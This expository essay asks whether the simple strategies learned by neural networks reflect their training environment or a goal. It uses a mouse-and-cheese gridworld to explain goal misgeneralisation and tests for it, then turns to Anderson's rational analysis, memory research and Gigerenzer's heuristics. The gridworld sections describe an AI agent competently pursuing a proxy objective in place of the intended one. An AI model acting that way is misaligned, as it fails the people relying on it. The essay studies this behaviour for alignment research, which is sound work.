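# Whether the learned heuristics of neural networks reflect their environment or a goal

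## Simple strategies in trained networks and two ways to explain them

An artificial neural network gets its abilities from a training process rather than from hand-written instructions, and those abilities often take a form that nobody planned. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks frequently find simple strategies: partial rules, shortcuts and lookup-like patterns that work well on the training data. Some image models recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and some recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites both findings as signs that a network can match human performance using different methods from humans.

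There are two ways to explain such a strategy. An environmental explanation is based on the situations the network met in training. For example, fingers and fish appear together in photographs, so a network trained on photographs learns to associate them. A goal explanation is based on what the network computes when it acts. Under this explanation, the network selects actions for their effect on some outcome and uses the strategy to bring that outcome about. A goal explanation seems far-fetched for an image classifier but is plausible for a network that moves through a maze or plays a game. Observing such a network may not show which explanation is correct, because a network that merely fits its training environment and one that pursues a goal can behave identically as long as the environment stays the same.

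### How training sets the weights

*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) defines a neural network as a function whose weights can be read as the strengths of connections in a graph. The network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a picture, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. The weights usually start at random values. Training then repeatedly runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. Each time, it calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight *w*, the step is *w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

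In reinforcement learning, the network learns from rewards rather than from a list of right answers. It acts in an environment where some outcomes carry a reward, and if an action leads to more reward than usual in a given situation, the update makes that action more likely there. The training objective is the loss or reward that drives the updates. The training distribution is the range of inputs or situations the network is trained on, and how often each occurs.

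This arithmetic does not require the network to represent the reward. Training uses the reward to change the weights from outside the network, and any weights that produce rewarded actions are sufficient. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training a model on an objective does not guarantee that the model will pursue that objective rather than a proxy that was correlated with it in training. The training process's optimisation of the network is therefore different from goal optimisation, which happens only if the network itself selects actions by their expected effect on some outcome.

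An observer of a network that acts sees its policy, which gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, use the standard notation π(*a* | *s*). A policy describes the network's behaviour but not how the network produces it. Two networks can have the same policy across the whole training distribution and behave differently outside it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, discuss this as underspecification, where many settings of the weights can satisfy the training data equally well but solve the problem in qualitatively different ways.

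### Heuristics, algorithms and tables

A heuristic is a simple rule that uses part of the available information and gives good answers in some environments without computing the full solution. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A general algorithm converts both lengths to a common unit and compares 1.1 with 1.2. A memorised table has answers only for pairs encountered before. A heuristic uses a single cue. Choosing the larger numeral gives 110 cm, which is wrong. Choosing the larger unit correctly gives 1.2 m, but it would also wrongly pick 1.2 m over 300 cm.

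Sasaki and colleagues also define a heuristic formally. Let *g* be the correct comparison rule. A rule *f* that relies on simple cues is a heuristic if *f* and *g* disagree on at least one pair of quantities. This test is clear, but its result depends on the range of cases. If the longer length in every pair were also the one in the larger unit, "pick the larger unit" would never err and would stop counting as a heuristic, even though it computed the same thing as before. People routinely use trained networks on cases that training did not cover, so it is safer to classify a network's rule by the information it uses than by whether it has failed yet.

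The line between heuristics and memorised tables is also blurry. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies networks that learned addition from data containing some wrong answers and reproduced those wrong answers too. One internal unit acted as a heuristic, responding to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The network stored one memorised exception by lowering this unit's response to that example from 2.07 to 0.18.

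Researchers find out such things with a few tools that act on activations, the values that a network's internal units take while it processes an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from the activations. In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and records how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher sets some activations to zero or to their average and checks what the network can no longer do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) applied all three to language models completing prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Patching located the parts of the model that affected the answer, probes showed from which layer onwards the answer was readable, and ablating the units behind one heuristic hurt accuracy mainly on the prompts to which that heuristic applied. Probes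 alone give the weakest evidence of the three because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe detects a correlation, and the network may not use the information it finds.

### A mouse on a five-by-five grid

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, with the idea of a navigation task in which the reward is always in the same place during training. Langosco and colleagues built it as a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese. A version small enough to work through by hand can show the problem.

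Number the columns of an open 5-by-5 grid from the left and the rows from the bottom, so that the mouse starts at (1,1) and the top right corner is (5,5). On each turn the mouse moves one square up, down, left or right, and a move off the grid or into a wall leaves it where it is. The episode ends with a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, or with nothing after 30 moves. In training there are no walls and the cheese is always at (5,5). Here are three mechanisms that a trained network might contain:

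- **The fixed rule.** Check the squares above and to the right. If both are open, toss a coin between them; if one is open, go there; if neither is, stay put.
- **The corner-seeker.** Work out the shortest route to (5,5) and take its first step, tossing a coin if an upward and a rightward step are equally good.
- **The cheese-seeker.** Do the same with the cheese's square as the destination.

These mechanisms produce the same policy in training. On the 16 squares in the first four columns and first four rows, each mechanism goes up or right with equal probability. On the rest of the top row it goes right, and on the rest of the right-hand column it goes up. Every episode takes eight moves along one of 70 possible routes and earns the full reward. A memorised table with 24 entries, one for each square except the top-right corner, would do equally well. No test that draws its cases from the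 training distribution can tell the mechanisms apart. Training covers only 24 of the 600 (25 × 24) combinations of mouse square and cheese square that would be possible if the cheese could lie anywhere.

If the cheese is moved to the top left, (1,5), the cheese-seeker goes straight up and reaches it in four moves, while the fixed rule and the corner-seeker still head towards (5,5). They reach the cheese by luck in one episode out of 16, when the coin comes up "up" four times in a row. With the cheese in the middle of the grid, they would reach it in 6 episodes out of 16, so the choice of test square matters. Langosco and colleagues allowed for such lucky hits in one experiment by computing how often an agent that treated the reward object as invisible would still hit it.

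Moving the cheese does not distinguish the fixed rule from the corner-seeker. Putting the cheese back in the corner and adding walls does, if the walls block every route made only of upward and rightward moves. A single unbroken wall is not enough, because it either seals off the corner or leaves a free path along two edges of the grid. Two staggered walls are enough, for example one filling (1,2), (2,2) and (3,2) and another filling (3,4), (4,4) and (5,4). The mouse must then pass the lower wall on the right and the upper wall on the left. Both planners take twelve moves: three right, two up, two left, two up and three right. The fixed rule always gets stuck at (5,3), with a wall above it and the edge of the grid to its right.

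| Test grid | Fixed rule | Corner-seeker | Cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, cheese at (5,5), as in training | cheese in 8 moves | cheese in 8 moves | cheese in 8 moves |
| Open, cheese at (1,5) | heads for (5,5) | heads for (5,5) | cheese in 4 moves |
| Walls, cheese at (5,5) | stuck at (5,3) | cheese in 12 moves | cheese in 12 moves |
| Walls, cheese at (1,5) | stuck at (5,3) | at (5,5) after 12 moves | cheese in 10 moves |

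The bottom row separates all three in a single grid, with no luck involved.

Real networks are less tidy than this, and the wall test can mislead in either direction. Suppose the fixed rule had one more clause: when stuck, go left until the square above is open, step up into it, then carry on as before. This mouse walks into the dead end at (5,3), backs out, and reaches the corner after 14 moves. It passes the test without planning, and only the two wasted moves show that it didn't plan. A corner-seeker, meanwhile, can fail the test if it can search no more than eight moves ahead. That is enough for every square in training, but the corner is twelve moves from the start of the walled grid, so the search finds nothing. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure in behavioural tests may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal.

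Langosco and colleagues tried to score behaviour more systematically in a small gridworld. They compared how probable a path would be if it came from an agent trying to reach some square with how probable it would be if it came from a "device", a policy with no target. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old location got a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorised a single path and moved at random elsewhere got 0.0674. The corner-seeker would presumably score high too. But the score depends only on the path, so the fixed rule must get the same score as the corner-seeker on the open grid, where both take the same path.

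Patching activations can test whether the network seeks cheese. An experimenter can record the network's activations on an open grid with the cheese at (5,1), then patch them into a run with the cheese at (1,5), without changing the mouse's position. If the network seeks cheese and the patch captures its representation of the cheese, the mouse should turn towards the bottom right. If the network seeks the corner or follows the fixed rule, the patch should not change what the mouse does.

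### Why a strategy arose and what the network does

The environmental explanation covers why the network has this strategy and not another. The strategy fits the environment structure, meaning the statistical regularities of the situations the network encountered, such as which cues occur together and how often each case occurs. Cognitive scientists have long explained human behaviour similarly, most systematically in John Anderson's rational analysis, which predicts behaviour by working out what would be optimal given a goal, an environment and minimal limits on computation. The goal explanation instead describes what the network does when it acts.

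Both explanations can be true of the same network, as they are for the corner-seeker. It plans a route to (5,5) and would plan a different one if a wall went up, so the goal explanation holds. The environmental explanation also holds, since the network aims for that square because every piece of cheese in training lay there. Only the environmental explanation applies to the fixed rule. If someone moves the cheese, the corner-seeker shows what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation: competent behaviour in a new environment that serves an outcome other than the intended one. The full-size network they trained on mazes is a messier case. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that it heads for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

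Moving the cheese is therefore the wrong experiment for deciding whether a network has a goal. It shows which outcome the behaviour tracks, if it tracks one. A mouse that walks past the cheese may still be a good planner with a different destination, so its failure to reach the cheese doesn't prove that it acts from mindless habit. Changing the walls is the better experiment, because it changes which actions lead to the corner while leaving the corner in place. If fit to the training environment fully explains the mouse's behaviour, it should keep moving up and right, as it did in training, and get stuck. If it selects actions for their effect, it should go left at (4,3), which it never did in training.

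The environmental explanation also has a weakness here. All three mechanisms fit the training environment perfectly, so fit alone doesn't determine which of them training will produce. That requires a further claim about which solutions training finds more easily. Even without that claim, the environmental explanation can predict the effect of changing the environment and training again, which a goal explanation of the finished network cannot do. If the cheese is at (1,5) in one training episode out of fifty, the fixed rule and the corner-seeker succeed in about 98.1 percent of episodes, including successes by luck, compared with 100 percent for the cheese-seeker. The gap is small, but training pushes against it in every batch that contains such an episode. Langosco and colleagues saw a large effect from a change of this size in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally lies at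 the far end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents far more likely to go after it when it appeared somewhere new.

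## Rational analysis: predicting behaviour from an optimal response to the environment

If the training environment explains a network's strategy, then someone who knows the environment should be able to predict the strategy without looking inside the network. Psychologists have made predictions of this kind about people since around 1990, using John Anderson's rational analysis. Anderson, who had spent fifteen years modelling mental mechanisms, argued in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) that psychologists can learn a lot about cognition by studying people's environment.

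### The six steps

Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, divides the method into six steps:

1. Specify precisely what the goals of the cognitive system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Make minimal assumptions about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal given steps 1 to 3.
5. Compare that behaviour with the experimental literature.
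6. If the predictions are off, revise the assumptions and repeat.

The theory consists of the assumptions in the first three steps, and the remaining steps derive its predictions and test them. Those assumptions mostly describe the world, so others can check them without knowing anything about the mind. This was much of the appeal for Anderson, who complained that psychologists kept inventing mechanisms whose only justification was that they predicted the results of one class of experiments.

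If we assume the mouse's goal is to reach the cheese, rational analysis correctly predicts that it will move only up or right on the five-by-five grid in training. All three mechanisms fit that prediction, so the analysis doesn't show which one the mouse uses.

Anderson took this separation from David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. Marr's computational level covers the goal of the computation and why that goal is appropriate. The level of representation and algorithm covers the procedure, and the hardware level covers its physical realisation. In depth perception from two eyes, the computational problem is to find which arrangement of objects probably produced the two flat images. It makes sense to look for a procedure that extracts the depth, and then for the neurons that run it, only after defining this problem.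 Marr compared studying neurons alone to studying bird flight by looking only at feathers, without aerodynamics.

Anderson at first thought that this advice applied only to vision. He changed his mind when he noticed three assumptions that Marr had left unstated: vision is a solution to the problem in question, the problem has a largely unique best solution, and something forced vision to adopt it. The mouse example already fits the second assumption poorly, because any mixture of upward and rightward moves is optimal on the open grid, so the analysis doesn't predict the even coin toss. In a neural network, the training process is the force that the third assumption requires. In people it could be evolution or learning, and Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, stay neutral between the two.

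### When to stop searching memory

Anderson argued that human memory could be optimal even though people forget so much. He compared it with a library catalogue rather than a computer's memory. A reader's keywords never fully determine which book they want, so the best a catalogue can do is estimate how likely each book is to be the right one and list the most likely first. The same problem arises in human memory, with a huge stock of memories and whatever cues the situation provides.

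Let *p* be the need probability, the chance that a person needs a particular memory now. Let *G* be the gain from retrieving a useful memory, and *C* the cost of considering one. The optimal procedure is to consider memories in descending order of *p* and stop when *pG* < *C*. If *G* is 50 times *C*, the search should stop once *p* drops below 2 percent. On this account, the memories below the cut-off are the ones a person forgets. They may still be stored, but the expected gain from considering them is less than *C*.

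Anderson's conference paper gives a slightly different version of the rule with two costs, one for retrieving a useless memory (*C*ₚ) and one for missing a useful one (*C*ᵣ). The search stops when *p* · *C*ᵣ < (1 − *p*) · *C*ₚ. Rearranging gives *p* · (*C*ᵣ + *C*ₚ) < *C*ₚ, which is the first rule with *G* = *C*ᵣ + *C*ₚ and *C* = *C*ₚ.

The hard part is estimating *p*. Anderson proposed combining the memory's history of use with the cues in the current context, by Bayes' rule. In odds form, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the estimate is

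odds of needing *A* = (odds given its history) × (product over cues *i* of P(*i* | *A*) / P(*i* | not *A*)).

The context factor explains an effect that Anderson had attributed to a mechanism. People who have learned the sentence "The lawyer is in the park" recognise it more slowly if they have also learned many other facts about the lawyer. In Anderson's earlier theory, a fixed amount of activation spread from the concept "lawyer", so more facts meant less activation for each. In the rational analysis, "lawyer" becomes a weaker cue as the number of associated facts grows, because each of *n* facts is relevant with probability 1/*n*. The two accounts predict different results if the experimenter tests some facts more often than others. Anderson ran such an experiment in 1976, and he reports that recognition time depended on the probability of a fact being tested, not on the number of facts.

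For the history factor, he borrowed a model of library loans. Books differ in popularity, following a gamma distribution (a flexible skewed curve) with index *v* and parameter *b*. Popularity fades with age, so that a fraction *r*(*t*) remains after time *t*, and loans happen at random at the resulting rate. If *R*(*t*) is the running total of *r* up to time *t*, the best estimate of the current loan rate of a book with *n* past loans is

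*r*(*t*) · (*v* + *n*) / (*b* + *R*(*t*)).

If we ignore fading and set *v* = 2 and *b* = 100 days, an average book is borrowed 0.02 times a day. A book with 8 loans in its first 100 days has an estimated rate of 10/200 = 0.05. This is lower than its own record of 0.08 because some of those loans may have been luck. The estimate rises linearly with the number of past loans and falls as the book ages. Practice and delay have roughly these effects on human memory, but the argument so far rests on an analogy between brains and libraries.

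### Headlines, speech to children and e-mail

Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, replaced the analogy with measurements by counting demands on memory in three records of daily life. A word in a *New York Times* headline requires a reader to recall what it refers to, a word spoken to a child requires the child to recall its meaning, and a message requires its recipient to recall who the sender is. For the messages, they used the senders of e-mails that Anderson had received.

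They took windows of 100 days (or 100 utterances, for the speech) and computed how a word's pattern of use inside the window predicted its use on day 101. "Reagan", for example, appeared on 52 of the 100 days in one window. They pooled all the words that appeared 52 times in a window to estimate the need probability of a word with that history.

| Record | Chance of use next, after use in a share *P* of the last 100 units | Exponent of the decline with time since last use |
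|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1986–87 | *P* | 0.73 |
| Speech to children | 0.76 *P* | 0.77 |
| E-mail, 1985–89 | 0.9 *P* | 0.83 |

The last column describes a power function, in which the odds of use fall in proportion to *T* raised to a negative exponent, where *T* is the time since the last use. For headlines, the fitted odds are about 0.14 one day after a word's last appearance, 0.026 after ten days and 0.005 after a hundred. Each tenfold increase in delay cuts the odds to about a fifth. An exponential decline, which removes a constant fraction every day, would put the odds after a hundred days at around one in a billion if it matched the values for days one and ten.

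Human forgetting slows over time in the same way. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler fitted his results with savings = 47.56 · *T*^−0.126 percent, with *T* in hours. This gives savings of about 48 percent after an hour, 32 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month. Psychologists had tended to expect an exponential curve, so no one could have assumed that the shapes would match.

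However, the exponents differ by a factor of about six. Anderson and Schooler predicted only the shape of the curve, because need odds affect behaviour through an intermediate step. Suppose the number of memories with odds *x* is proportional to *x*^−*k*, a skewed pattern that also fits word frequencies and the sizes of firms. A search that starts with the likeliest memory reaches one with odds *q* after going through all those with higher odds, and their number is proportional to *q*^−(*k*−1). If need odds decline as *T*^−*c*, retrieval time therefore grows as *T*^(*c*(*k*−1)). This is again a power function, but its exponent depends on *k*, which nobody measured for human memories. A similar argument applies to the odds of recall. Exponential curves in the environment would therefore have refuted the theory, but a difference between the rate at which people forget and the rate at which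 need odds decline in headlines could not have.

The spacing effect is a more demanding test. When people study an item twice and take a test soon afterwards, they do better if the two study sessions were close together. When the test comes much later, they do better if the sessions were far apart. Anderson and Schooler looked for the same pattern in their three sets of records by selecting words and senders that occurred exactly twice in a window, and they found the reversal in all three. The reversal makes sense for headlines, because a name that appears twice in one week and then vanishes for two months was probably a passing story, while a name whose two appearances were a month apart is more likely to be a lasting topic. According to Anderson and Schooler, no existing theory of memory mechanisms adequately predicted the practice, forgetting and spacing effects together.

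### Choosing which cards to turn

Rational analysis can also change what counts as a mistake. In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other". Only A and 7 can reveal a violation, but people typically choose A and 4. Psychologists long treated this as a failure of logic.

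Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people treat the task as choosing informative data about a rule that may or may not hold in the world. A calculation of this kind shows why the 4 might be worth turning. Suppose the rule is "if a car has a certain fault, its warning light comes on". A mechanic thinks it equally likely that the rule is true or that the fault and the light are unrelated. Ten percent of cars have the fault. The light comes on in 10 percent of cars without the fault and, if the two are unrelated, in 10 percent of cars with it. The mechanic starts with one bit of uncertainty, and the table shows how much of it each inspection should remove on average. The last column repeats the calculation with all three 10 percent figures raised to 50.

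| Car to inspect | Rare (10 percent) | Common (50 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the fault (the A card) | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Light is on (the 4 card) | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Light is off (the 7 card) | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |
| No fault (the K card) | 0 | 0 |

When the fault is rare, a car with its light off almost certainly has no fault whether or not the rule is true, so the mechanic learns very little by inspecting it. The best two choices are then the ones people usually make, whereas the two that logic prescribes are best when the fault and the light are common. Oaksford and Chater assume that most properties in everyday rules are rare (few things are ravens, and few are black), and that people in the laboratory rely on habits suited to such rules. In *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, Chater and Oaksford call this a radical reinterpretation of findings that psychologists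 usually take as evidence of irrationality.

When the rule is "if you drink beer, you must be over 18", people do choose the equivalents of A and 7. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute this to an inborn module for social reasoning. Chater and Oaksford instead say that the task is different, with its own rational analysis and correct solution. That is plausible, since someone enforcing a drinking rule wants to find offenders and has no interest in whether the rule is true. But it also means the analysts changed the goal in step 1 to fit the new result.

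### What "optimal" means here

The optimum is the analyst's benchmark. The analysis doesn't require people to calculate bits of information, or memory to apply Bayes' rule. Anderson and Schooler say that whatever memory is doing "parallels a correct statistical inference", without committing to how. Their derivation uses a one-at-a-time search but doesn't depend on it, and they say they would prefer a parallel process. The analysis would succeed just as well if memory traces faded passively at the right rate.

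The goal in step 1 is likewise a criterion that the analyst uses to grade behaviour, and the system need not represent it. A successful rational analysis is therefore no evidence that a system optimises for a goal, because rational analysis perfectly predicts the behaviour of the fixed-rule mouse, which has no goal.

Anderson stated as a principle that the cognitive system always optimises the adaptation of behaviour. Because evolution often fails to optimise, he treated this principle as an empirical hypothesis, to be judged by how well the theories that use it predict. Chater and Oaksford add that a prediction derived from the optimum can be wrong even for a system that performs very well. In the travelling-salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of towns, many routes are nearly as short as the best one but very different from it, and a system could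 choose any of them.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Early rational analyses assumed very little about the cost of computation. In the memory case it is a single constant, *C*. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths extended the method in 2020 under the name of resource-rational analysis, in which the cost of thinking is part of what the optimal strategy optimises. In simplified form, the best strategy *h*\* from the set *H* of strategies that the system is able to run is

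*h*\* = argmax over *h* in *H* of ( E[utility of the result of *h*] − E[cost of running *h*] ),

where E stands for the average over the situations in the environment and "argmax" picks out the strategy with the highest value.

In the earlier comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m, suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 point, that converting both lengths to one unit always gives the correct answer but takes effort worth 0.2 points, and that "pick the larger unit" takes effort worth 0.02. If the shortcut is right in 90 percent of cases, it scores 0.88 on average against 0.80 for conversion, so it is the resource-rational choice. If it is right in only 70 percent of cases, it scores 0.68 and conversion is better. The two strategies score the same at 82 percent. If a correct answer is worth 10 points instead, conversion scores 9.80 against 8.98 even when the shortcut is right 90 percent of the time.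 The best strategy therefore depends on effort and stakes as well as the environment.

Resource rationality helps explain behaviour that would look suboptimal if computation were unlimited. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) notes that it has also attracted researchers in AI alignment, who have to build systems that serve people with limited cognitive abilities. But finding the optimal heuristic *h*\* itself uses limited computation, and so does deciding how long to search for it. *The roots of rationality* (Bhui, Dorst and colleagues) concludes that this regress makes resource rationality an approximation at best, and that some inflexible core must stop it. It suggests that slower processes such as development or evolution may supply that core.

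### Can anything be made to look optimal?

Anderson's sixth step lets the analyst revise the assumptions when a prediction fails, and resource rationality adds a cost function that the analyst can also revise. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that many Bayesian models of the mind are "just-so stories" because their builders choose the assumptions after seeing the data, and other kinds of model often fit equally well. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a related argument in 2011, that models have too few constraints if they specify no mechanism and are not based on measurements of the environment.

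Griffiths and three colleagues replied in 2012 that the critics had confused a framework with the models that people build in it. They argued that a framework need not be falsifiable as long as each model is, and that using one does not commit anyone to the claim that people are optimal. This defence is fair, but it implies that any particular analysis is only as good as the independent evidence for its assumptions. The analysis of the beer-drinking version of the selection task looks weak by that standard unless something other than people's choices shows that their goal has changed. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes a better example from a fast-paced video game. Researchers first measured the precision of players' movements in simple tasks, then predicted differences in how they played by assuming optimal choices given that precision. Because they measured precision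 separately, they could not adjust it to fit the play.

The environment needs the same treatment, and in 1991 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that Anderson seldom gave it. Anderson's analysis of how people form categories assumed that features vary independently within a category, roughly as the features of animals might within a species. Gigerenzer pointed out that natural features often depend on one another, and that doctors identify diseases by looking for symptoms that occur together. He suspected that Anderson had started from Bayes' theorem and then assumed an environment that suited it.

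The memory work is the best answer to this objection, though not a complete one. *Recency and Context* tested another independence assumption, that the effects of recency and context on need odds do not depend on each other. Four experiments on people contradicted it, although the combined rational and environmental analyses still accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the experimental results. In *The environmental basis of memory* (2023), Anderson, Schooler and three colleagues returned to the question with far larger samples of tweets and Reddit comments. The statistics resembled those of the older records, but none of the existing mathematical models of memory they tried predicted the detailed patterns well. A new model did better, largely because it included the span of time over which an item occurs, a variable they had found by studying the environment. This is how step 6 should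 work, because they revised a description of the world that anyone can check against more data.

A match between behaviour and an accurately measured environment doesn't prove that the environment shaped the behaviour. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists in 1979 against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over where arches meet under a dome. Any dome on arches has these spaces, although the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that they seem designed for decoration. Power-law forgetting could also be a by-product. If each memory trace fades exponentially, and the rates vary between traces according to a gamma distribution with index *v* and parameter *b*, the average strength after time *t* is (*b*/(*b* + *t*))^*v*, which is a power function at long delays. A brain with traces that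 varied in this way would produce this curve in any environment. A newspaper in which stories fade at varied rates would produce it too, so the two curves could match without the brain or the newspaper having influenced the other.

Anderson and Schooler believe that the link between forgetting and the environment is causal, but they accept that someone could still argue the correlation is accidental. The spacing effect is evidence against the simplest account of forgetting as a by-product, in which memory traces only fade and add up. On that account, moving the first study session further into the past can only weaken the total, so wide spacing should never help. A more complicated mechanism might reproduce the effect by accident. Ruling that out would require changing how often old information becomes useful again and seeing whether forgetting changes with it, but nobody can raise a human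 population in a world where the need for old information declines exponentially.

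## Ecological rationality: heuristics that fit an environment without optimising

Anderson's method starts from the best possible response to an environment. In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had already argued that organisms can manage with simple methods that are far from the best response, provided those methods suit their environment. Ecological rationality, the research tradition that grew out of this idea, judges a heuristic by how well it suits its environment. Its supporters agree with Anderson that the environment explains much of behaviour, but they doubt that the explanation needs an optimum.

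### Simon's ant and scissors

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon dealt with the limits of the organism that chooses and promised a sequel on its environment. In the sequel, published in 1956, he imagined an animal that needs only food and lives on a bare surface with a few scattered heaps of food. The animal can't see far. It wanders until it spots a heap, then walks over and eats.

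An animal needs little intelligence to live this way, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each step brings 1,000 new places into view and one place in 10,000 has food. The animal then has about a 10 percent chance of spotting food at each step. If it can store enough energy for 100 steps, it will starve before seeing any food about once in 22,000 searches. A map would shorten its walks but barely improve its chances of survival. If food were ten times scarcer, though, an animal without a map would starve in 37 percent of its searches.

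Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, describes an ant walking home across a beach, turning aside for pebbles and small dunes. Its path looks complicated when drawn, but the complexity comes from the beach. The ant does have a goal and a rough sense of where home is, but an observer shouldn't treat every bend in the path as evidence of planning.

Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the environment as one blade and the actor's computational abilities as the other. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) says that most theorists of human inference looked only at the second blade and took Simon to mean merely that people have limited minds.

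Simon said that such minds satisfice, meaning that they set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least £300,000. The seller only has to compare each offer with that figure, whereas finding the optimal rule would require knowing how many offers will come, how likely each price is and what it costs to wait.

### Which city is larger?

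Gigerenzer and Goldstein turned this idea into an exact procedure for judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They called it take-the-best. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, and works as follows:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess. If you recognise both, go on.
2. Recall what you know about both cities on the most valid cue you haven't tried yet.
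3. If the answer is yes for one city and not for the other, stop and choose the city with the yes.
4. Otherwise return to step 2. If no cues are left, guess.

The validity of a cue is *C*/(*C* + *W*), where *C* and *W* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers it gives in the pairs where it distinguishes the cities. Being the national capital has a validity of 100 percent, but this cue distinguishes the cities in only 2 percent of pairs. Having hosted an exposition has the next highest validity, at 91 percent, and the football cue has a validity of 87 percent. When both cities are familiar, neither is the capital and only one has hosted an exposition, a person using take-the-best picks the exposition city, even if the other has a football team, a university and a stop on the intercity railway.

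Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the procedure with nine cues on the 3,403 pairs formed by the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about the ones they recognised. The table shows the average share of correct answers across all these levels of knowledge.

| Method | Correct answers |
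|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8 percent |
| Weighted tallying (add up the validities of the positive cues) | 65.8 percent |
| Multiple regression | 65.7 percent |
| Tallying (count the positive cues) | 65.6 percent |
| Minimalist (take-the-best with the cues in random order) | 64.7 percent |
| Weighted linear model (also subtracts for negative cues) | 62.3 percent |

Take-the-best matched regression with less than a third of the information. It looked up an average of 5.9 pieces per pair of cities, while its rivals looked up all 20 (nine cues plus recognition for each city).

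The table is weaker evidence for stopping at the best cue than it seems. The Minimalist lost only about one percentage point by trying cues in random order. The weighted linear model did badly because negative facts about a familiar city sometimes outweighed recognition, so it chose a city the simulated person had never heard of. When only one of the two cities was recognised, it was the larger one in 80 percent of cases, a figure Gigerenzer and Goldstein took from a survey of 26 Chicago students. When they gave the linear models the same recognition rule as take-the-best, the gap between them disappeared.

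The competition also had no separate test data. The cue validities and regression weights came from the same 83 cities that appeared in the questions, so the results show how well each method summarises known facts, not how well it predicts new ones. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this by fitting each method to half of the objects in 20 data sets, on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates, and testing it on the other half. Regression was more accurate than take-the-best on the half used for fitting, with 77 percent correct against 75, but less accurate on the new half, with 68 percent against 71.

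### When one cue outweighs the rest

Suppose that three yes-or-no cues predict a city's size, and that adding up their weights always gives the right answer. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, a city with only the first cue scores 4 and a city with both of the others scores 3. The later cues can never overturn the first, and the third can never overturn the second, so take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum. The scores behave like three-digit binary numbers, which anyone can compare by finding the first digit that differs. In general, the two rules always agree if each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it:

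*w*ᵢ > *w*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *w*ₙ.

Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory. The weights 3, 2 and 2 fail the condition, because a city with only the first cue scores 3 and a city with the other two scores 4, so take-the-best picks the wrong one. But three cues allow eight profiles, which form 28 pairs, and this is the only pair on which take-the-best and the weighted sum contradict each other. (In two other pairs the weighted sum is a tie, and take-the-best follows the second cue.) The heuristic can therefore do well even where the condition fails, unless the pair it gets wrong comes up often.

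Bullock and Todd, in *Made to Measure*, illustrate why frequency matters with two professors who advise students choosing between job offers from pairs of universities. The first gives the right advice on 80 percent of the possible pairs and the second on 70 percent, but students may still be wise to ask the second. Suppose there are ten possible pairs, and two of them make up half of all real decisions, with the rest equally common. If the first professor is wrong only about those two, the first professor's advice is right for half of real decisions. If the second is wrong only about three of the other pairs, the second's advice is right for 81 percent. An exam that asked about every pair once would wrongly rank the first professor higher. Researchers who test a trained network face the same problem if they give equal weight to cases that were common and rare in training.

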